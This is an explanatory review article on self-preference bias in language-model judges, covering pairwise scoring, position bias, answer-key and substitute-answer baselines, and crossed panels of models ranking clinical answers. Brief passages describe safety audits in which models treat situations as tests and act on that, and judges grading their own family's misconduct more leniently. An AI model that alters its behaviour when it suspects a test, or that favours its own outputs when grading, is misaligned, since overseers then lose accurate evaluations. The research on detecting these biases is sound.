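# Self-preference and self-recognition bias in language model evaluators

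## Language model judges and the two properties in question

Self-preference is the tendency of a language model to favour its own text when grading. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of writing to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers call a language model a judge when someone gives it instructions, called a prompt, to score, rank or choose between pieces of text. The same model can write an answer in one conversation and grade it in another, where the prompt doesn't name the author. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Researchers disagree about whether judges favour their own answers because they recognise them.

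Language model judges cost less than human graders. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, spent $77.81 on having two models score 2,000 answers, and put the cost of human graders at $5,000 to $7,500. Model judges also suit questions that have no answer key. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-bench, a chatbot test with 80 questions, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

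Developers also use judges in training. In reinforcement learning, a judge's score can serve as the reward, so the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge scores highly. Judges often work from unstated criteria; *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers the use of written rubrics instead. A biased judge does more damage in training than on a leaderboard. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) warned in *G-EVAL* that a model rewarded by a judge of its own kind could overfit to that judge's criteria and drift from the real aims of the task.

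Safety testing is a newer use of language model judges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit that ran about 4,100 investigations per model and scored behaviour such as deceiving users on a ten-point scale. The card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a judge that rated each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treated its situation as a test and acted on that. About 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses this card.

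### Choosing between two texts and scoring one

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives it a mark. Zheng and colleagues added a reference solution to either format where one existed, mostly for mathematics. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 pairs for ten models to 190 for twenty. Single-answer grading scales better, though its marks tend to shift when the judge changes.

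Either format can yield a finer measure than the bare verdict. Before a model outputs a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked judges to answer "1" or "2" and used the probabilities of those two tokens:

confidence in own text = p(own) / (p(own) + p(other))

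Suppose a judge gives the token for its own summary a probability of 0.56 and the token for the rival summary 0.24, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens. Its confidence in its own summary is then 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. A judge with a confidence of 0.51 would choose the same summary, so the probabilities distinguish a weak preference from a strong one.

For single marks, *G-EVAL* weights each possible mark by its probability:

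score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If a judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the weighted average is 4.1. Liu, Iter and colleagues used this average as the final score because judges nearly always output whole numbers and often repeat the same one, which leaves many texts tied. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so they sampled its answer 20 times and estimated the probabilities from how often each score appeared.

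Panickssery and colleagues put pairwise comparisons and individual ratings on one scale by dividing the judge's mark for its own text by the sum of the two marks. If a judge gives its own text 4.1 and the other text 3.4, the result is about 0.55. The choice of format still matters, because their pairwise comparisons showed self-preference while Meta's Llama 2 gave nearly the same mark to every source when it rated summaries one at a time.

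### Position bias

Judges also tend to choose an answer because of its position in the prompt. To measure this position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-bench question twice and showed each pair of answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The label "Assistant A" explains part of Claude-v1's inconsistency, since its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants. The test was hard because the answers were so similar that even people could not always tell them apart, and the bias is probably weaker when answers differ more.

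The direction of the bias varies between models. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found that Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no position preference with two answers but favoured the last when given three or five. Longer answers strengthened these preferences. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) accordingly lists separate measures for how often a judge keeps its choice after a swap and for which position it favours. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that the bias persists, to widely varying degrees, in recent judges that handle images as well as text.

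The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. They also suggested randomizing the order, so that the bias evens out over many comparisons. Panickssery and colleagues instead averaged the judge's confidence across the two orders. Averaging cancels the bias, but it can hide how inconsistent a judge is. A judge with 0.9 confidence in whichever answer comes first will give its own text 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. The average is 0.5, the same as for a judge that sees no difference between the answers. It therefore helps to know how often verdicts flip when the order changes. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%, so Llama 2's self-preference score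 comes almost entirely from small differences in confidence.

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove self-preference, because a judge that favours its own text in both orders looks consistent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes the broader point that reversing the order and pooling several judges reduce the variation among judges but do not remove a bias they all share.

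### Self-preference and self-recognition

Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts from other models and from humans, and self-recognition as its ability to distinguish its outputs from those texts. They use "self" in an empirical sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself. Self-preference defined this way may be entirely fair, since a model that writes better answers should prefer them. Unwarranted self-preference is the part that the quality of the text does not justify.

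A model can claim a text as its own without recognizing it. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the author of a text from a list of all ten. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right about all its own texts and wrong about all the others, without distinguishing between them. A fair test of self-recognition has to compare a model's answers on its own text with its answers on text it didn't write.

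A judge can prefer its own text without recognising it. Davidson and colleagues showed models several answers to a question and asked each model which one it had written. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, so both models mostly picked Opus's answer. The pattern barely changed when the researchers asked which answer the models preferred instead of which they had written. A general preference for the better answer explains why the stronger models favoured their own work, even if they didn't recognise it.

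A judge could also recognise its own text without favouring it. On some questions in the same study, models identified their own answers more than 90% of the time, often from a stock preamble, a refusal or unusual formatting. A judge could notice these cues and still score only the content. Being told who wrote a text need not create a preference either. Anthropic tells Claude models that Claude wrote a transcript of bad behaviour, then compares their scores with those they give the same transcript under another model's name. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to be clearly more lenient when told that Claude was the author, by 0.1 points out of 10.

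### The first reports

The two best-known early reports date from 2023. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and compared the win rates of six models under human and model judges. GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate than humans gave it, and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the researchers could not determine whether the bias existed. In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) studied evaluators such as BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore, which score a summary by how probable its words are under a given language model instead of asking a model for a judgement. Across 20 such evaluators and news articles from two collections, summaries tended to score higher when the evaluator's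 underlying model had also written them. The effect was strongest when model size and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) also matched, and when the evaluator compared the summary only with the source article, not with a human-written summary.

### What a 70% preference could mean

In a hypothetical example, models A and B each answer the same 100 questions. A then judges each pair of answers in both orders and picks its own answer in 140 of the 200 judgments, or 70%.

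A model that chooses its own answers 70% of the time when judging may simply have written better answers. That could explain its preference if human graders also choose those answers 70% of the time. But if the human rate is 55%, the 15-point difference still needs explaining. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the model's rate alone as ambiguous, and limit their own measure to pairs of answers that two other models score as nearly equal.

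A may also write and judge by the same standard. If A treats caveats as a sign of care, it will include them in its own answers and reward them in any answer, including B's. *G-EVAL* offers some evidence for this. With GPT-4 as judge, summaries by the related model GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than summaries by freelance writers, even in the cases where human graders had preferred the writers' summaries. Liu, Iter and colleagues suggested that the model might apply the same idea of quality when writing and grading. However, their human benchmark was weak because the graders' agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

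Familiar style could produce the same 70% even if A applied no standard of good writing. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes judges as in effect equating quality with likelihood, the probability that the judge assigns to a text. A assigns a high likelihood to its own habitual phrases, whether or not they are good writing. Text by another author with the same habits would benefit just as much, which is one reason to expect judges to favour related models.

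A may also favour its own answer because it recognises the answer as its own. In that case, hiding the authorship without changing the answer's quality or style would remove A's advantage. Panickssery and colleagues argue for this kind of causal link, partly because self-preference rose with self-recognition when they fine-tuned models.

The effect of guessing is easy to overlook. Suppose A's answer is clearly better on 40 of 100 questions, and A can't tell which answer is better on the other 60. If A guesses at random on those 60, it will pick its own answer about 30 more times, for a total of about 70. Guesses can also favor the judge's own answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that judges often pick their own answer on questions they got wrong, and that they might vote the same way if another model had supplied that answer.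 In that case, the vote would result from the judge's inability to evaluate the question, regardless of who wrote the answer. Guessing can also make a judge look fair, since a judge that guesses at random on every pair will choose its own answer about half the time. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude any judge that picks the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs with a wide gap in quality.

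### An older model as judge of a newer one

Developers have begun to ask older models about their successors. As an experimental extra check, Anthropic prompted Claude Mythos 5 to review the company's assessment of whether its successor, Mythos 5.1, behaves as intended, and gave it access to many internal Slack channels. Mythos 5 was reviewing a document about the newer model. If it graded the newer model's answers or conduct directly, every explanation for A's 70% would apply, because a successor often shares training data and methods with its predecessor and may well write like it. The older model's approval is useful evidence if it is a response to good conduct. But if it is a response to a familiar style or a standard the two models share, the older model would approve just as readily of a successor that had its own faults.

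## Tests that separate self-preference from better answers

How often a judge chooses its own answers, and how highly it marks them, depends on their quality as well as any bias. A fair judge may choose its own answers 90% of the time against a much weaker model, while a biased judge may choose its own only 45% of the time against a much stronger one. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the marks ten judges gave their own text with those they gave other models' text. Kimi K2.6 marked its own text 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 marked its own 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 marked its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers added controls. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 could barely have shown a preference in any case, because each put at least 81% of its marks on two neighbouring scores.

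To identify the unwarranted part of a judge's self-preference, researchers need to determine which answer is better without relying on that judge's verdict.

### Questions with a checkable answer

When a task has answers that can be checked, researchers can test whether a judge prefers its own answers because they are correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven judges from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. They used mathematics problems from MATH-500, multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge from MMLU, and short programming tasks from MBPP+, where a program runs each solution against test cases. Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, so that the judges' rates of self-preference could be compared. ("1B" means about one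 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.) The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, and two contradictory verdicts also counted as a tie.

An answer key can't settle which answer a judge should prefer when both are right or both are wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore took the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct, and computed two rates for each judge:

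legitimate share = votes for its own correct answers / all votes for its own answers

harmful rate = votes for its own wrong answers / all questions it got wrong

Suppose the judge's answer is correct on 80 of 100 such questions and the opponent's is correct on the other 20. The judge chooses its own answer on 76 of the 80 and on 12 of the 20. Its raw rate is 88%, its legitimate share is 76/88, or 86%, and its harmful rate is 12/20, or 60%. Most of its votes for itself are right, but it also usually chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong.

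The strongest real judges also combined a high legitimate share with a high harmful rate. On MATH-500, the legitimate share was 96.57% for Qwen2.5-72B and 95.16% for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. On the other two tasks, their shares were between 81% and 89%. Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82, but they also judged more accurately, so much of strong judges' self-preference is warranted. However, when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, compared with overall rates of 55% and 52%. This harmful rate tended to rise with ability, although stronger models made fewer mistakes and so had fewer wrong answers to favour.

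A judge can have a high harmful rate because it cannot evaluate hard questions, regardless of who wrote the answers. Matching on correctness also does not control for style, so a judge may prefer a long, confident wrong answer to a terse correct one, whoever wrote it.

### Outside ratings of quality

Much of what judges grade has no answer key. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to such tasks, partly because even a persuasive essay contains facts that someone can check, but they did not test this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the key with the combined verdicts of three outside models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They describe a judge's choice with a simple model:

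P(judge prefers its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the other one, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the answers are equally good and the judge has no bias, δ and b are both 0 and the probability is 0.5. An unbiased judge would choose with probability σ(δ), so the average difference between the two probabilities measures the bias:

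self-preference score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the outside models give them. Chen, Wang and colleagues computed it on 500 items from each of AlpacaEval (everyday requests to a chatbot), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) and a set of German-to-English translations.

Subtracting the outside models' estimate can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly undervalued its own AlpacaEval answers, even though it rated them higher than its opponent did. It gave them a 52.3% win rate over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama gave them 50.0% and the outside models gave them 54.5%. Other judges overrated their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B had a score of 25.6% before it was trained to be an assistant and 0.2% afterward. Training for step-by-step reasoning made no consistent difference. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct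 scored 2.6%, and two reasoning models built on the same base scored 4.8% and 0.6%.

A self-preference score of a few points is hard to interpret because the outside ratings are imperfect. Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The people preferred the larger model's answer in 63% of pairs, and the outside models did so in 66%. But the people and the outside models chose the same winner in only 74 pairs, and at those rates they would agree on about 54 by chance.

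Pooling the outside models also leaves in place any preference they share. If the judge shares it too, the subtraction removes that preference along with the real difference in quality, and the judge looks less biased than it is. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark that compares each judge with two others on the same response, acknowledges that a bias common to all three would not be detected. Models do share ways of reading that people lack. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, model judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, against 0.44 for human ratings. Chen, Wang and colleagues capped the length of the answers, which limits this problem.

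Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested how much of the bias depends on style. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and dropped it from the outside judges for this test. With both answers in the attractive style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3% to 1.4%. Humorous rewriting lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 8.4% to 5.9%. Because some self-preference remained, they suggest that content contributes as well. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, similarly found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it rose again when they neutralised the style more fully.

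Rewriting may have changed more than style, though. A strong model can repair a weak answer while rewriting it, which would bring the two answers closer in quality. A judge that mostly guesses would then get a lower self-preference score even if its preferences stayed the same. It would still choose its own answers about half the time, but the outside models would now choose them nearly as often. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked that rewriting preserved meaning, but they report that check only for answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which needed less repair than a small model's answers.

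### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for judges that can't tell which answer is better. They start by splitting self-preference into an earned and an unearned part. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is the better one. Let *E* be the average probability that the judge votes for itself on those questions, and *U* the average probability that it does so on the rest. Then:

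overall self-preference = aE + (1 − a)U

A judge that always chose the better answer would vote for itself at rate *a*. Subtracting *a* gives the bias:

bias = (1 − a)U − a(1 − E)

The first term is unearned credit, the votes a judge gives its own worse answers. The second is unrecognised merit, the votes it fails to give its own better ones. In the example with 100 questions, *a* is 0.80, *E* is 76/80 = 0.95 and *U* is 12/20 = 0.60. Unearned credit is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 and unrecognised merit is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the bias is 0.08. This is the gap between the judge's raw rate of 88% and the 80% of questions on which its own answer was better.

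The two terms can cancel. If the judge had chosen its own answer on only 68 of the 80 questions it got right, *E* would be 0.85, unrecognised merit would also be 0.12 and the bias would be zero, even though the judge would still choose 60% of its own wrong answers. The score used by Chen, Wang and colleagues is a difference of this kind, so it can hide the same two errors. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on *U*, which corresponds to the harmful rate but uses the judge's probabilities instead of its final verdicts.

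Their baseline shows how large *U* would be without any self to prefer. For each question the judge got wrong, they find another model that also got it wrong. They put that model's answer in place of the judge's, keep the opponent's correct answer, and ask the judge again:

excess = P(vote for its own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

Suppose the judge in the example votes for the substitute on 10 of the 20 questions. It voted for its own wrong answers on 12, so the excess is 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points. The judge would have cast 10 of those 12 votes for a wrong answer anyway, leaving only two that self-preference could explain.

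Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 queries in reruns of four earlier studies, including those by the two Chen groups. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 51% of the original findings stayed statistically significant. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the judges whose preference remained after the correction. On MATH-500, it gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers, which leaves a corrected excess of 20.0 points. That estimate is based on only 20 examples, because such a strong model makes few mistakes, and the excess ranged from 4.9 to 38.8 points depending on the opponent.

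The 89.6% is an average over very different judges. On MATH-500 the average reduction was almost 99%, but judges whose self-preference fell below zero pull that average up. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 30.6% to −5.1%, a reduction of 117%, because it was more likely to vote for another model's wrong answer than for its own. Qwen2.5-72B, in contrast, kept more than a third of its original figure. On MMLU more of the preference remained, with an excess of 23.3 points out of 65.4 for Llama-3.3-70B and 19.3 out of 62.0 for Qwen2.5-72B.

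A remaining excess could have several causes. The substitute is wrong too, but it may be shorter, clumsier or less confident. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the MMLU result may come from persuasive styles that models pick up in training. In that case, the judge might respond the same way to any text written in such a style. A strong model's mistakes may also be more convincing to any reader than a weak model's.

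A judge may also favour its own wrong answer because it reaches the same wrong result when grading. It would then favour any answer with that result, but not a substitute with a different error. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. Agreement with the final answer therefore can't explain all of the excess, and the reasoning and the wording remain possible causes.

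Roytburg and colleagues also tried using only the two substitute models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. For Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the excess from 11.6 points to 3.9, with a standard error of 3.9, so the remainder is indistinguishable from zero. They consider the alternative matching methods consistent with their main results, and for most judges the direction of the effect stayed the same. But much of Qwen2.5-32B's apparent self-preference may have come from comparing its mistakes with those of models of a different ability.

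The baseline is weakest on open-ended tasks, where "wrong" only means that an answer lost to the opponent's. In the rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiments, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own losing summaries than for other models' losing summaries, by 17.8 points on one news collection and 22.8 on the other. This is weaker evidence against the original finding than it seems, because the substitute summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and a losing summary by one of these could still be better than GPT-4's. The result also depends on the judgments of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model that decided which summaries had lost.

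### Model size and reasoning before the verdict

The baseline changes what the evidence shows about size. Chen, Wang and colleagues reported that larger models have less self-preference, with a score of 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, both judged against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But a judge that guessed on every pair would score about 42% if the outside models let its answers win 8% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues reran the comparison with the answers and outside verdicts that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released:

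| Judge | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest models choose roughly at random, whoever wrote the answer. The larger ones vote for their own worse answers less often, but a larger share of those votes depends on the answer being their own. Imperfect matching could again inflate the larger judges' excess votes for their own answers, because a losing answer by a 32-billion-parameter model may be better than most of the substitutes' losing answers.

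Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges had lower harmful rates on MATH-500 and MMLU when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and that models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates. However, reasoning did not consistently reduce the excess over the baseline. On MMLU, it reduced the excess of Llama-3.3-70B from 23.3 to 9.7 points. On MATH-500, the excess of Qwen2.5-7B was 18.9 points with reasoning and 9.4 without, though the 9.4 figure comes from only 29 examples. Reasoning can lower the harmful rate by helping a judge find the correct answer, without making the judge treat its own mistakes the same way as other models' mistakes.

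### Pairs of equal quality

Yang and colleagues test for self-preference with pairs of answers that are almost equal in quality, rather than with right and wrong answers. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored twenty other models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers count as equal if their overall scores are within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

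Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equal ones by other models, in both orders. Only a judge that chose its own answer both times counted as preferring it. For comparison, the judge also saw equal pairs by two other models, one of which the researchers had designated as the target:

bias = rate of choosing its own answer both times − rate of choosing the target both times

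Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, giving it the highest bias, 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, with rates of 19.3% and 42.2%. Eight models leaned towards their own answers, nine leaned against them and three were close to zero. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001 only because it almost never chose the same answer twice, whoever had written it.

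Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Bias also varied among models that judged accurately. Of the thirteen judges that chose the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a wide gap in quality, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than 0.08 and three fell in between. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 both chose the better answer in 82% of these pairs, but the earlier version had a bias of 0.024 and the later one 0.226.

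The pairs may be less equal than the method assumes. The two scoring models' marks for the same answer differed by a median of 0.38 points, more than the 0.25-point threshold that separates equal from unequal pairs. Averaging the two marks removes some of this noise. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers, chosen to be hard to tell apart, by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. The main results also held when the researchers varied the threshold between 0 and 0.75.

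Subtracting a judge's rate for other models' answers does not fully remove the effect of its general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The target among other models' answers is chosen arbitrarily, so a judge that favours long answers will choose the target when it is the longer of the two and reject it when it is the shorter, and the preference has no effect on the average. The same preference does raise the judge's rate for its own answers if they tend to be long. The subtraction corrects for how often a judge's choice changes with the order of the answers, but not for a style that it favours in anyone's writing. LongCat-Flash-Chat may therefore favour itself or merely favour answers written the way it writes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may prefer a style it seldom uses. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate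 a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for those of its whole family.

One way to reduce the bias is to have judges compare the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately before choosing a winner. The idea is that a familiar style can sway an overall impression more easily than five narrower comparisons. In a test of four models with a strong bias towards themselves, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still recognise clearly better answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat alone improved by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less on average. The printed prompt also tells the judge to output only a single letter, so there is no written record of the five comparisons. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first did not work as well, and sometimes raised the bias slightly.

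### Corrections to a model's own draft

A model that favours its own writing might also resist corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capitals or avoiding commas. They collected drafts that broke an instruction, and for each found a small edit that fixed the error without breaking anything else. The program confirmed both the error and the fix, so no model had to judge whether the edit was an improvement.

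The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation, with its own draft in view. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation, where the prompt called the text "a draft response". Neither knew that the program had approved the edit. The measure is the difference between their rejection rates:

gap = author's rejection rate − other model's rejection rate

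Self-preference would lead models to reject correct edits to their own drafts more often than other models do. Over 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the correct edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a gap of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). Guey and Bougault conclude that self-preference is weak or absent in this task, but say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. An effect as large as the 10-point excess in the worked example could therefore have gone unnoticed.

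The upper end of the interval, 2.7 points, depends on which models were used for comparison, so it doesn't reliably set a tighter limit. Author models in all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits to their own drafts, while the comparison models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Llama's gap of −28.2 points thus mostly reflects a high rejection rate among the other models judging its drafts, which can hide an author model's tendency to reject corrections.

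The task also depends little on taste. A missing capital letter is clearly a mistake, so a judge could accept the correction and still prefer its own prose to someone else's. In 38 of the 39 cases where authors rejected a correct edit, they cited a fault in the edit, such as spoiling a limerick's rhyme scheme. Frontier models might behave differently, but Guey and Bougault left them out because they make too few mistakes on IFEval.

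Guey and Bougault propose having models from all the other families judge every draft, to separate an author's leniency from the strictness of whichever model it is paired with. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a related design for medical questions, in which eight models each rank the same eight answers.

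## Panels in which every model judges every model

In a crossed panel, every model answers every question and then judges all the answers, including its own. The verdicts fill a grid with a row for each author and a column for each judge. Within a row, the answers stay the same and only the judge changes, so researchers can compare verdicts without first deciding how good the answers are. The diagonal holds each model's verdicts on its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) leaves the diagonal empty in its four-family panel because it measures only preference for related models.

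Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues used a panel of eight models for *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Their main measure compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank it gets from the others:

rank difference = (sum of the other judges' ranks) / (J − 1) − rank from the author's own model

J is the number of judges. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive difference means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did on average. Suppose seven other judges rank model A's answer 3rd, 4th, 4th, 5th, 5th, 6th and 8th, for an average of 5. If A ranks its own answer 3rd, the difference is 5 − 3 = +2.

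Subtracting the other judges' scores from the score a model gives its own answer removes the effect of the answer's quality, but the difference can still be positive because the model writes and judges by a standard that the other judges don't share.

The difference also slightly overstates how far judges promote themselves, because moving one answer up a ranking pushes another down. If each of eight judges moves its own answer up one place, the other seven answers in its ranking fall by a seventh of a place on average. Each answer then gains one place from its own model and loses an average of a seventh of a place with the others, which gives a difference of 1.14 places.

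Random ranking is a more serious problem. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own 4.5th on average. If the other judges place that answer 7th, the difference is +2.5 without any self-preference, and if they place it 2nd, the difference is −2.5. Noise therefore makes models that write weak answers seem to favor their own work and models that write strong answers seem to underrate theirs.

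### Eight models and 620 clinical questions

Ansari and colleagues took 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform, covering 30 specialties. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line, answered every question in the role of the relevant specialist. Each model then read all eight answers at once, in random order and without names. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst without ties. The ranking did not have to follow the scores. The study comprises 13,760 judgments, including those from 200 simulated consultations and two smaller checks.

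On the clinical questions, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked them (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The difference was in the same direction for all eight judges, and correcting for the order of the answers did not change the result. The table also gives the average rank of each model's answers across all eight judges, the score difference (the judge's mean score for its own answers minus the other judges' mean score for them) and the share of rival answers that each judge ranked below its own.

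| Judge | Average rank of its answers | Rank difference | Score difference | Own wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
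| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The two GPT-5.6 models account for much of the average. The mean rank difference for the other six judges is 0.77. The question's specialty mattered far less than the judge. The difference ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, which is no more variation than chance would produce.

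GPT-5.6 Sol disagrees most clearly with the rest of the panel about its own answers. It ranked them about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Because 4.7 is so close to the middle of the list, random ranking could explain only 0.2 places of the gap.

The Qwen results are less secure. Ansari and colleagues point out that the Qwen models' answers rarely won, yet both models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. But the other judges gave Qwen 3.8 27B's answers an average rank of about 7.0, so a judge with no self-preference that ordered the list at random on one question in eight would also get a rank difference of +0.32.

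Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers when the study came out. Without that review, the rank difference shows that a model ranks its own answers differently than the other judges do, but not which ranking is right. Each model answered each question only once, and each judge ranked the answers once under each condition, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between runs.

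### Why wins, scores and ranks disagree

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the rival answers, but most of these wins reflect an opinion that the whole panel shared rather than self-preference. Opus gave its answers an average rank of about 1.04, compared with about 2.0 from the other judges.

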